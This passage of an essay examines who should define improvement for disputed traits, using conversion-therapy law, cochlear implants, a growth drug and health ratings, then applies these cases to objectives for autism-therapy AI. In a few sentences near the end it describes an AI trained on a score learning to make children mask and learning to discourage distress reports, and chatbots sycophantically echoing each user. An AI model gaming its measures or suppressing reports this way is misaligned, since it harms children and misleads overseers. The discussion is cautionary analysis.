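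Until 1987, the manual kept a diagnosis for people distressed by their own homosexuality, according to *Using the Generic Model of Psychotherapy to Develop a Culturally-Sensitive Approach*. A man in 1980 might well have been distressed because he could lose his job, and the diagnosis treated that as a problem with him, even though basing it on his own distress looks like deference to the individual.

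The committee's test would not remove autism as a whole from the manual, because many autistic people have impairments, such as difficulty with speech or toileting, that would remain in a tolerant society. Being gay does not cause such impairments. The test is more useful if therapists apply it to one trait at a time, as Ne'eman does when he asks what harm a trait causes.

### Conversion therapy in the courts

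Conversion therapy is treatment meant to change someone's sexual orientation or gender identity. The major American medical and psychological associations reject it as ineffective and harmful, and by 2026 Colorado and 25 other states had banned it for minors. Colorado's 2019 law prohibited licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's orientation or identity, but let them support "identity exploration" and assist a client undergoing gender transition.

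Kaley Chiles, a Colorado counselor, challenged the law as it applied to her. She said that she only talks with clients and starts from their goals, which sometimes include reducing unwanted attractions. On March 31, 2026, in *Chiles v. Salazar*, eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that the law discriminated against her viewpoint. They sent the case back to the lower courts instead of striking the law down outright (Howe, 2026, *Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado's ban*). The lower courts must now apply strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that its restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws survive strict scrutiny, and the majority hinted that this one would not.

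The opinions in *Chiles v. Salazar*, excerpted by Barnett and Blackman (2026), disagree sharply over professional authority. Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, cited the history of the psychiatric manual to argue against deferring to experts. When psychiatrists still considered homosexuality a disorder, he wrote, a state following Colorado's reasoning could have forbidden counselors to affirm gay clients. Justice Jackson, the lone dissenter, answered that medical practice requires "competence, not debate", and that states have always set standards for treatment. She cited former patients who reported lasting trauma and suicidal thoughts.

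Gorsuch is right that a professional consensus can be badly wrong, but his example also shows how one gets corrected. Gay people testified about their lives, researchers studied people outside the clinic, and the profession changed its mind. The same kinds of testimony and research now count against conversion therapy. The Court ruled on free speech and did not find that the therapy works or is safe.

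The case also shows that a child client's stated goals are hard to rely on. A 14-year-old whose parents have told him that his feelings are sinful may sincerely ask a counselor to remove them. Starting from that goal would respect his words, but someone should first find out what would happen at home if he stated a different one.

Michigan agreed in July not to enforce its ban on conversion therapy (Pluta, 2026, *MI agrees not to enforce conversion therapy ban*). A federal judge partly revived a challenge to Washington State's law (Law360, *Case Challenging Ban On 'Conversion Therapy' Reopened*). *State Conversion Therapy Laws*, a tracker run by the Movement Advancement Project, which supports the bans, notes that states can still regulate the practice.

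The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1322* (2026), in force since July 1, redefined conversion therapy as steering a patient toward a "predetermined" orientation or identity, whichever one it is. Justice Kagan, who joined the majority, had written that a viewpoint-neutral law would raise a harder question, and the new wording seems designed to address that point. The act also lets former patients sue at any time, because legislators found that many do not connect their injuries with the treatment until decades later. The governor signed it on June 1 and barred the use of state funds for the practice, according to Wilson's *Colorado governor signs bill allowing people to sue for damages* (2026).

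A rule against predetermined outcomes is an interesting model for other objectives because it limits what the professional may decide in advance without specifying a correct result. However, it does not leave everything to the patient, since the act also covers any attempt to reduce attraction to a particular sex, apparently even when the patient asks for it.

Authority is therefore divided. Professional bodies set ethical standards, adults can largely choose for themselves, and states have less power over talk therapy for minors than they had before the March ruling. That ruling would probably not protect treatment like Kirk Murphy's, because Chiles did not contest the state's power to ban physical methods.

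### Cochlear implants and sign language

For a long time, doctors and teachers who could hear defined improvement for deaf children as better hearing and speech. Cochlear implants, which the FDA approved for children aged two and over in 1990, serve that goal directly. A processor worn outside the head turns sound into signals, and electrodes in the inner ear pass them to the hearing nerve.

The National Association of the Deaf (NAD), the main US organization of deaf people, condemned the decision in 1991. It argued that regulators had little evidence about the long-term effects on children, had not properly consulted deaf people, and were permitting invasive surgery on patients too young to consent. These complaints reflected a broader view, defended by the psychologist Harlan Lane, that signing deaf people are a linguistic minority and not a group of patients. More than 90% of deaf children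 have hearing parents, so the adults who decide for them usually don't sign and know few deaf people.

In 2000 the National Association of the Deaf (NAD) dropped its opposition to cochlear implants for children. It accepted that parents could make an informed choice to give their child an implant, described the device as a tool and not a cure, and urged families to attend to the whole child, including language and literacy. By then, many more children had implants and researchers knew more about the results. NAD could change its position without conceding that deafness was a defect, because a child with an implant can still learn to sign and belong to a deaf community.

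The evidence that cochlear implants help with speech is good, although results vary. Niparko and colleagues (2010) followed 188 American children who received implants before age five. Their spoken language improved faster than expected from their progress before the implants, especially among those who got them youngest. On average, though, they did not catch up with hearing children within three years.

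Whether families should also sign is harder to determine. Geers and colleagues (2017) followed 97 children with cochlear implants. More than 70% of those whose families had not signed with them reached age-appropriate spoken language, compared with 39% of those whose families had signed for at least three years. But signing may not have caused the difference, since parents may keep signing because a child is struggling with speech. Many hearing parents are also beginners who sign single words while speaking, which does not give a child a full sign language.

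Studies of fluent signers are more encouraging. Davidson, Lillo-Martin and Chen Pichler (2014) tested five children with cochlear implants whose deaf parents had signed with them from birth, and found that their English was similar to that of hearing children from signing families. The sample was very small, though, and most deaf children do not have parents who sign fluently. Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2016) reviewed 11 studies and concluded that the evidence could not show whether adding sign helps or hinders speech.

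Supporters of early surgery also argue that the decision cannot wait until the child is 18. Sharma, Dorman and Spahr (2002) measured the brain's responses to sound in 104 children who were deaf from birth. Responses were usually normal in those who received an implant by about age three and a half, and usually abnormal in those who received one after seven. Waiting until 18 therefore rules out an implant at the age when normal responses are likely.

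The same argument supports early sign language. Mayberry, Lock and Kazmi (2002) compared deaf adults who had learned American Sign Language at school age. Those who had heard and spoken English before losing their hearing signed well, while those who had known almost no language in early childhood signed poorly. Deaf adults who had signed from infancy also did better in English than those who had almost no early language. The most urgent danger is that a child will have no usable language in the first years, which an implant alone does not always prevent.

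Parents still set the goals for deaf children, usually on clinicians' advice. Some laws now define those goals more broadly than speech. Under a 2015 California law, officials track young deaf children's language milestones in American Sign Language, English or both, so a child who signs fluently but speaks little can count as making progress.

For autism therapy, the deaf case supports teaching communication early and by any means that works. It gives much less support to normalization goals. Behavior analysts often say that children must learn skills in the preschool years or lose the opportunity. This is plausible for language, but there is no comparable evidence of a critical age for learning to make eye contact or keep one's hands still, so the argument should be limited to skills that have a critical age.

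### A drug that makes children taller

Achondroplasia, the most common form of dwarfism, results from a change in a gene that regulates bone growth. About 80% of people who have it were born to parents of average height. Its most visible feature is short arms and legs, but it can also cause sleep apnea, bowed legs, spinal compression and a narrowed opening at the base of the skull, which endangers some infants.

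Vosoritide, a daily injection made by BioMarin, partly counteracts the effect of the gene while a child's bones are still growing. In the main trial, Savarirayan and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 121 children aged 5 to 17 to the drug or a placebo for a year. Children on the drug grew about 1.6 centimeters more. The trial's main measure was growth speed, and the children's body proportions and quality of life did not clearly improve in that year.

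The FDA approved the drug in 2021 because of the growth results, on condition that the company gather evidence about adult height. The FDA and the company had agreed on an outcome that is easy to measure and appears quickly. Spinal compression may take decades to develop, so a one-year trial could hardly have detected a benefit there.

Little People of America, the largest US organization of people with dwarfism, responded cautiously. It has long presented dwarfism as part of human diversity, and it wanted research to focus on medical complications and quality of life instead of height. Some members feared the drug would tell children they needed fixing. Others wanted it for their children, hoping longer arms would make it easier to reach a light switch or wash without help.

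These hopes are reasonable, but added height is only a proxy for them. A lower light switch would solve one of the problems, and even a large gain in height might not prevent spinal surgery. Later research has begun to examine some of the complications, including pressure at the base of the skull in infants. If the drug prevents these complications, people who reject height as a goal could still support using it.

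Parents decide with their doctors, and they cannot wait for the child to grow up, because the drug stops working once the growth plates close. The case resembles autism mainly in what trials measure. Whether a trial reports faster growth or lower autism scores, families still have to guess whether the child's life will be easier. But height can matter for practical tasks, while it is hard to name a practical task that flapping less makes possible.

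### Who should rate a health condition

Health economists define improvement using quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). They calculate these by multiplying years of life by a rating of the person's health, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. Researchers may obtain the ratings by asking people how many years of life they would give up to be healthy. Someone who considers ten years with a condition as good as six healthy years rates the condition 0.6.

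Suppose the public rates a condition 0.4 and patients with it rate it 0.6. A health service can pay $120,000 for either of two treatments. One cures a person who would otherwise live with the condition for ten years. The other saves the life of someone who has the condition and will live with it for ten more years.

| Treatment | Using the public's rating (0.4) | Using patients' rating (0.6) |
|---|---|---|
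| Cure | (1 − 0.4) × 10 = 6 QALYs, at $20,000 each | (1 − 0.6) × 10 = 4 QALYs, at $30,000 each |
| Life-saving treatment | 0.4 × 10 = 4 QALYs, at $30,000 each | 0.6 × 10 = 6 QALYs, at $20,000 each |

If the service pays at most $25,000 per QALY and uses the public's rating, it will buy the cure and let the other patient die. If it uses patients' rating, it will save that patient and refuse the cure. Higher ratings protect disabled people's lives but make treatments for their condition look less valuable, so neither group's ratings are better for disabled people in every respect.

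Sackett and Torrance (1978) found a gap of about this size, with the public rating life on dialysis 0.39 and dialysis patients rating it 0.56. Other comparisons show smaller gaps. Dolders and colleagues (2006) pooled earlier studies and found no significant difference overall, while Peeters and Stiggelbout (2010) found that patients generally gave higher ratings. Pyne and colleagues (2009) found that people with depression rated it worse than the public did, so the disability paradox can't be assumed to hold for every condition.

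Those who favor the public's ratings argue that taxpayers fund the service and that anyone might need any treatment, so the whole population should set priorities. They add that patients may have lowered their expectations. Those who favor patients' ratings reply that the public is guessing, often out of fear.

Countries differ on whose ratings of health they use. In England, NICE, which advises the health service on which treatments are worth their cost, has patients describe their health on a questionnaire and values the answers using ratings from the general public. Sweden's pricing agency prefers ratings from people living with the condition. The choice matters most for severe illness. The British public's ratings that NICE used for many years put the questionnaire's worst state at −0.59, meaning worse than death, while a Swedish set based on people's ratings of their own health put it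 at 0.34. Part of that gap comes from different survey methods, and people in the very worst health can seldom answer a survey.

In the United States, Oregon proposed to ration Medicaid treatments based partly on a telephone survey in which residents rated various symptoms and disabilities. The federal government rejected the plan under disability rights law in 1992 because the ratings undervalued disabled people's lives, and approved a version without the ratings the next year. The 2010 health care law barred Medicare from using quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) as a cutoff for coverage.

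Agencies use health ratings to divide budgets, not to change anyone's behavior, so the comparison with autism is looser here. An agency can also calculate the result both ways before deciding, which a therapist treating one child cannot do. But an autism program's funders face the same choice when they ask whether parents, autistic adults or the public should judge how much a trait detracts from a life.

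### Features that seem to matter

| Case | Harm apart from stigma | Reversibility | Age at intervention | Can people have both? | Who decides now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexuality and gender conduct | None from being gay | Uncertain, and harm may emerge late | Childhood onward | No, if the aim is to remove an attraction | Individuals, within professional and legal limits |
| Deafness | Serious if the child lacks a full language | The device comes off, but lost years of language do not return | Often under two | Yes, an implant and sign | Parents |
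| Achondroplasia | Yes, including spinal compression | Injections can stop, but added growth stays | Until growth ends | Partly, with the drug and better access | Parents, once regulators approve |
| Health ratings | Depends on the condition | Agencies can revise them | Any | Yes, by reporting both results | Public agencies and legislatures |
| Autism therapy | Depends on the trait | Largely unknown | Mostly preschool | Often | Parents, within insurers' limits |

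The four cases chosen here cannot prove a general rule. They are famous partly because someone objected successfully, and four others might suggest different lessons. Laws, money and protest also affected each outcome, so no single feature explains any of them.

Whether a trait causes harm apart from stigma seems to matter most in these disputes. Psychiatrists abandoned the effort to cure homosexuality after accepting that it caused no general impairment, but few people in the dwarfism community object to preventing spinal compression. One can make this comparison without deciding whether disability is a mere difference.

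If a change is irreversible, that is a reason to wait until the child can decide. But if an intervention works well only at an early age, the effects of waiting are irreversible too. Where no such age limit is known and waiting does little harm, as with most normalization goals, the child can decide later.

The dispute over implants probably calmed mainly because parents could seek speech for a child without giving up sign language. Deaf organizations could then defend sign language without opposing surgery. Many autism goals allow a similar arrangement. A boy can learn to use a speech device and go on flapping his hands, and a program can teach him to ask for a break while his school makes the classroom quieter. Kirk Murphy's treatment allowed no such arrangement, because it counted as a success only if he stopped behaving in ways considered feminine.

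## Writing an objective when disagreement remains

People can compromise on many goals in autism therapy, but someone still has to write the compromise in a form that a program can follow. A developer has several options, each of which depends on an assumption that may be false. The developer could pursue only shared goals, weight goals by how much support they have, let the people affected veto some goals, or let each person opt in to the disputed ones. A developer who doesn't know whose judgment to trust could also hedge, change the surroundings instead of the person, or build nothing.

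### Scoring two programs

Suppose a company can release one of two programs for autistic children. The effects below are invented and given in standard deviations. The endorsement figures come from the 235 autistic adults surveyed in *The Social Validity of Behavioral Interventions*.

| Goal | Endorsed by | Effect of program A | Effect of program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better communication | 91.5% | 0.3 | 0.4 |
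| More independence | 88.3% | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| More eye contact | 20.1% | 0.8 | 0 |
| Less motor stimming | 11.9% | 0.6 | 0 |

Program A mostly changes how a child looks to other people. Program B does slightly more for communication and independence. The winner depends on the scoring rule:

| Rule | Program A | Program B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add all the effects equally | 1.9 | 0.7 | A |
| Multiply each effect by the share who endorse the goal | 0.68 | 0.63 | A |
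| Multiply each effect by support minus opposition | −0.53 | 0.56 | B |
| Add only the effects on shared goals | 0.5 | 0.7 | B |

The equal sum gives a standard deviation of eye contact the same weight as a standard deviation of communication, so A's large visible effects determine the result.

A still scores highest when goals are weighted by endorsement, which looks more democratic. Because this rule treats opposition as weak support, A's effect on eye contact adds 0.8 × 0.201, or 0.16, to its score, even though four in five respondents opposed that goal.

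The third rule corrects this. The survey's six-point scale had no neutral option, so respondents who did not endorse a goal disagreed with it at least slightly. Eye contact therefore has a weight of 0.201 − 0.799, or −0.598, and A loses 0.48 points for increasing it. A won under the second rule, but B would win if each opponent counted for even a twentieth as much as a supporter.

The company could also change the result by dividing the goals differently, even if no one's opinion changed. Suppose it split communication into two goals, making requests and answering questions, each with the same effects and support that communication had. B would then win the endorsement-weighted count by 1.00 to 0.96. The survey had separate items for motor and vocal stimming, and people answered them so similarly that the researchers merged them when grouping the goals. A company that scored both would count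 nearly the same opinion twice.

None of the four rules works well for the minority who want help with eye contact. They get no help if B wins, and if A wins, they get it only with a program against stimming, which they may not want. The 20% figure is an imperfect measure of how many people want this help, because respondents said what therapy should aim for, not what they wanted for themselves.

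### Pursuing only shared goals

Scoring only the shared goals does not stop a program from advancing the disputed ones. If the company improved A so that it raised communication by 0.6, A would win 0.8 to 0.7 and still suppress stimming as much as before. A developer who wants to prevent that suppression has to prohibit it explicitly.

Training can miss even a goal that everyone shares. Chatbot developers train a model to predict which answers raters will choose. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof that this model can rank the answer every rater preferred below the alternative. The model has to score all answers with one formula, and the formula that best fits the other comparisons may get the unanimous one wrong. The proof doesn't show how often this happens.

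### Weighting goals by support

Weighting assumes that there is a fair way to combine people's opinions. Social choice theory is the study of how to do that, and Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, urged AI developers to use it. They give an example in which 23 people rank three options. Suppose the options are possible priorities for a children's app:

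| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Asking for help | Joining games | Coping with noise |
| 4 | Asking for help | Coping with noise | Joining games |
| 9 | Joining games | Coping with noise | Asking for help |
| 4 | Coping with noise | Asking for help | Joining games |
| 2 | Coping with noise | Joining games | Asking for help |

Under the Borda count, an option gets two points for each first place and one for each second place, and coping with noise wins with 25 points. Under an instant runoff, coping with noise drops out because it has the fewest first places, and asking for help then beats joining games by 12 to 11. Under ranked pairs, the organizers compare the options two at a time. Each option beats one rival and loses to the other, so they ignore the closest result, and joining games wins.

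All three methods are respectable, but they produce three different winners from the same ballots. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions unless one person dictates the outcome.

Developers who train a chatbot on human ratings use a voting rule, whether or not they know it. Halpern and colleagues show that, under idealized conditions, the standard method ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count. This rule favors answers most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Near-duplicates can also change its result, much as splitting communication in two changed the winner between A and B.

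Further training can then make the chatbot almost always give the answer that a narrow majority prefers. Suppose 55% of raters prefer one of two answers, and the chatbot initially gives each answer half the time. In the formula Halpern and colleagues describe, a setting controls how hard training pushes toward answers that score well. At a setting of 1, the chatbot gives the preferred answer 55% of the time. At 10 it does so 88% of the time, and at 20 it does so 98% of the time, so the 45% of raters who preferred the other answer would hardly ever see it.

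Simple votes also leave out how strongly people feel. Suppose one program gives everyone a benefit of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and half 1. The average benefit is the same, but a developer who cares about fairness might prefer the first program. If each person makes only one comparison, the developer cannot tell whether people are indifferent or split between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough in principle.

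Asking for numerical ratings tempts people to exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a rater who thinks an answer deserves a 3 and expects two others to give it a 6. By reporting 0, the rater lowers the average from 5 to 4, closer to their own score. The median is 6 either way, so a developer who expects organized campaigns to skew the ratings should consider using it.

Another approach gives extra weight to the people with most at stake. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that these people often have a stronger claim and know more about the harm. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) applies a similar idea to research budgets, treating the choice of whose feedback to collect as a decision about whose welfare takes priority. For an autism program, that could mean spending far more per person to learn what nonspeaking children want,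 because cheap online surveys miss them. But someone has to decide who has most at stake, and parents, autistic adults and therapists would probably disagree.

### Vetoes and opting in

Giving a group a veto means accepting that some objections should block a goal however many people support it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that can write out copyrighted stories. Most users might enjoy it, but the copyright holders could have the right to refuse. Autistic people could similarly veto any program that tries to reduce harmless stimming. That would rule out Program A even if it greatly improved communication.

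About 28 of the 235 respondents endorsed reducing motor stimming, and about 47 endorsed increasing eye contact. A group veto on these goals would overrule those minorities.

Letting people opt in avoids this for those who can choose for themselves. The company could release B and offer separate eye-contact lessons to anyone who asks. If the lessons worked as well as A's, a man who wanted them would gain 1.5 on the goals he cares about (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.8), compared with 1.3 from A, and nobody would try to stop him from flapping his hands.

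Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that people writing instructions for an AI model often distinguished between what it should do by default and what it should do on request. One wrote that the model "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". Of the 229 respondents who mentioned human-like behavior, 57% wanted it and 33% rejected it, and a setting could satisfy both groups.

But opting in works only if people can choose freely. An employer might make eye-contact lessons a condition of promotion, so the app should not tell employers who has signed up. Children are a harder case, because letting a parent opt in for a four-year-old brings back the disputed goal for the people the default was supposed to protect. But if only the child can opt in, children who cannot make the request are excluded. A reasonable compromise would let parents add a disputed goal only if they can name a harm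 it would prevent, and would end the lessons if the child keeps refusing.

### AI that represents several views

Instead of giving every user the same answer, an AI system could try to represent people's disagreement. Researchers call this aim pluralistic alignment. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three versions, which would lead a chatbot to handle the question "Should I practice eye contact?" differently:

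- **Overton pluralism:** The chatbot presents the range of reasonable views, including the case for practicing and the case against. The name comes from a political term for the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable.
- **Steerable pluralism:** The chatbot answers from a perspective that the user has specified, such as wanting to stop masking.
- **Distributional pluralism:** The chatbot gives each answer as often as people in some population would. If it matched the 19-goal survey, about one user in five would hear "yes".

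The distributional version is useful for simulating an opinion poll but poor for giving advice, because the answer a user gets would depend on chance. Sorensen and colleagues add that it would repeat common views more often than rare ones, even when the common views are harmful. The Overton version suits someone who has not decided, though the developer still has to judge which views are reasonable. The steerable version is a form of opting in.

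Later research has shown that developers can build such systems, but there is less evidence that the systems represent people faithfully. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for training a single small model to present several views, whereas an earlier system combined separate models for different communities. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, reviewed 70 works, 29 of which clearly stated both a pluralistic aim and whose views they used. Only four of the 29 dealt with Overton pluralism, and all four used the views of a whole population. None checked whether a model covered the range of views within a group, such as autistic people who do not speak.

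An accurate prediction for a whole population can hide serious errors about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose an option. A model that reverses the two figures gets both groups wrong but still correctly predicts the overall result of 50%. If the groups were parents and autistic adults, a developer who checked only the total would miss both errors.

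People may also be undecided, which training cannot easily represent. *LIVS* (2025) collected residents' judgments of AI-generated images of public spaces and used them to train an image model. About half of the comparisons stayed neutral, and the researchers concluded that no single fixed model could resolve every local conflict. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a dissertation that includes this project, explains that the training method needed one preferred image from each pair, so the team had to reduce judgments on several criteria to a single label. It treats neutral answers as a possible reason to hold more discussions, rewrite the criteria or restrict how people use the model. The survey of therapy goals had no neutral option, so the 49% support for school readiness could hide many people who were unsure.

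A system can also look balanced overall while each user hears only their own side. A chatbot might agree with a father that his son should stop flapping, and an hour later agree with an autistic woman that nobody should interfere. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that chatbots' tendency to agree with users can remove disagreement from the conversations where it matters. It illustrates the problem with two leading models under deliberate pressure from users. This cannot show how common the problem is, but a developer could test for it by having users with opposite opinions ask the same question.

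### Standards for a particular role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that combining preferences is the right aim. They propose that an AI system follow standards suited to its role, which the people it affects would negotiate. Human raters already apply a standard, rather than just report what they like, when they judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless. For a general assistant, the standard would include helping people make informed choices without pretending to know which option is best for them.

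A standard for a social skills tutor might require it to teach what the learner asks for, explain which skills are disputed, and never describe a harmless habit as a fault. People who disagree about eye contact could still accept that standard, because it doesn't require them to agree on whether eye contact should be a goal.

When people cannot agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think separate systems are often acceptable as long as each has little effect on outsiders. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a group of friends who split up and go to different restaurants. Separate systems suit autistic adults who want different coaches, but they work badly for young children, because parents would choose the system and the child would live with the result. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that someone may need to represent small children in these decisions, but choosing that person again raises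 the question of who speaks for the child.

### Choosing without knowing whose judgment is right

A developer might be unsure whether professionals or autistic adults are right about eye contact. One response is to estimate how likely each view is to be correct, multiply that probability by how much is at stake if the view is correct, and choose the option with the best total. The philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a version of this approach in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020).

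Suppose a professional counts all four goals equally, so A leads by 1.2 points. On autistic adults' net support, B leads by about 1.1 points. If a point matters equally on both scales, the developer should choose A if the professional's view is more than 48% likely to be right. But the two scales may not be comparable. Someone who thinks that suppressing a harmless habit is a serious wrong might say that a point on the second scale matters three times as much. The developer should then choose A only if the professional's view is more than 73% likely to be right. The survey can't show which conversion is correct.

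Conitzer and colleagues describe a related method that uses ethical principles in place of voters. One ranking of the programs could be based on safety, another on independence and a third on the child's own wishes. This method is also vulnerable to duplicates, because a company that added "dignity", "autonomy" and "self-determination" as separate principles might be giving one idea three votes.

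Sometimes a developer can avoid the calculation by starting with the option that is easier to change later. The company could release B now and add eye-contact lessons if better evidence supports them. If it included the lessons from the start, a child might learn to hide distress and not easily unlearn it. Teaching a first language is an exception because it cannot be delayed.

### Changing the surroundings or building nothing

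A program that makes a classroom quieter may leave a child's eye contact, stimming and skills unchanged. All four scoring rules would then give it zero, although autistic adults, parents and professionals all gave high priority to changing what the adults around a child do. The developer could correct this by scoring an outcome such as distress at school, which can fall when the child learns to ask for a break or when the teacher turns off a buzzing light.

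Sending the child to an empty room would also reduce distress, so the objective should count time with classmates too. Changing the surroundings also requires someone who is able and willing to do it. An app can show a teacher that most of a boy's meltdowns follow loud noise, if his family agrees to share the information, but it cannot make the school act. Some problems, such as self-injury caused by a toothache, would continue even in a quiet classroom.

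Building nothing scores zero on all four goals, so a company using either of the first two rules would prefer releasing A to building nothing. A scores below zero only under the rule that subtracts opposition, so only a company using that rule would reject A if A were the only option. A developer who gives no goal a negative weight has therefore ruled out "do not build" from the start, unless the program has harmful side effects and the developer measures them.

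Whether not building is the better choice depends, as with A4A's objection to AI toys, on what the child would otherwise get.

### Why better weights cannot fix a bad measure

All the scoring rules assume that the effects are real improvements. Leo and Max, the two imaginary boys in the same program, had identical scores for hand-flapping and autistic behavior, although Leo was calmer and Max was hiding his distress. Any weighting of these two measures gives them the same total. Subtracting points for reduced stimming doesn't help either, because Leo would lose as many points as Max even though Leo just had less reason to flap.

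Training an AI system on such a score makes the problem worse. If rewarding a child for sitting still lowers the flapping count in two weeks, while finding the source of the child's distress takes two months, an algorithm will tend to learn the quicker method. It would then be training the child to mask, even though no one chose masking as a goal.

A veto on a goal can fail for the same reason. A company might promise not to train eye contact and then reward "attention", which its camera measures by tracking the child's gaze. The people with the veto therefore need to see the measures as well as the goals.

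A system's results alone may not show how it achieved them. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested how closely AI models followed different organizations' ways of making decisions. In one field, models that differed widely in how closely they did so still produced similarly accurate results. A therapy app could likewise reach its communication target by helping a child or by wearing the child down, and reviewers would have to watch some sessions to find out which.

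### Safeguards for a disputed objective

A developer can limit the damage from a bad objective by measuring distress separately. Before a program starts, the family could record the child's sleep, meltdowns and willingness to go to school for a few weeks. The developer would pause lessons if distress stayed well above that level. For example, a limit of two extra meltdowns a week would have paused the program for Max, whose meltdowns rose from three to six a week, but not for Leo.

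The limit on distress should be separate from the main score. If distress were a term in that score, a large enough gain in communication could outweigh it. Developers should also keep some checks out of training, because an algorithm rewarded for lower reported distress might learn to discourage reporting.

The child also needs to be able to stop the program, and a stop button only helps if the child understands it and can press it. Before using the program for anything disputed, an adult could let the child practice stopping a dull video and see whether they can do it reliably. A child who cannot would need someone present who knows their signs of refusal. Adults who use such a program themselves should be able to quit without losing a service, a discount or a saved record of progress.

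People outside the company who have no financial stake in longer use should review the results. They need access to the records of people who dropped out as well as those who stayed, and the power to suspend the program, since a panel that can only advise may have no effect. The paper on the 19-goal survey suggests hiring autistic adults as paid consultants and supervisors, though it acknowledges that too few programs have tried this to show what works best.

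The objective should also have an expiry date. A goal that suits a four-year-old may be wrong at seven, and an algorithm may find new shortcuts after a year of training. On that date, the company and the reviewers would look at the distress records, the refusals and any new research, and decide whether to keep each goal and each measure. If they cannot agree to renew a disputed goal, it should lapse, so that the people who want it have to make the case again.

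For an app that helps autistic teenagers with conversation, the resulting objective might read:

> Help users say what they want to say, by speech, typing or symbols. Do not score or reward eye contact or stillness. Offer eye-contact practice only to users who ask for it, and let them end it at any time. Pause lessons if distress stays above the agreed limit. This objective expires after one year unless the outside reviewers renew it.
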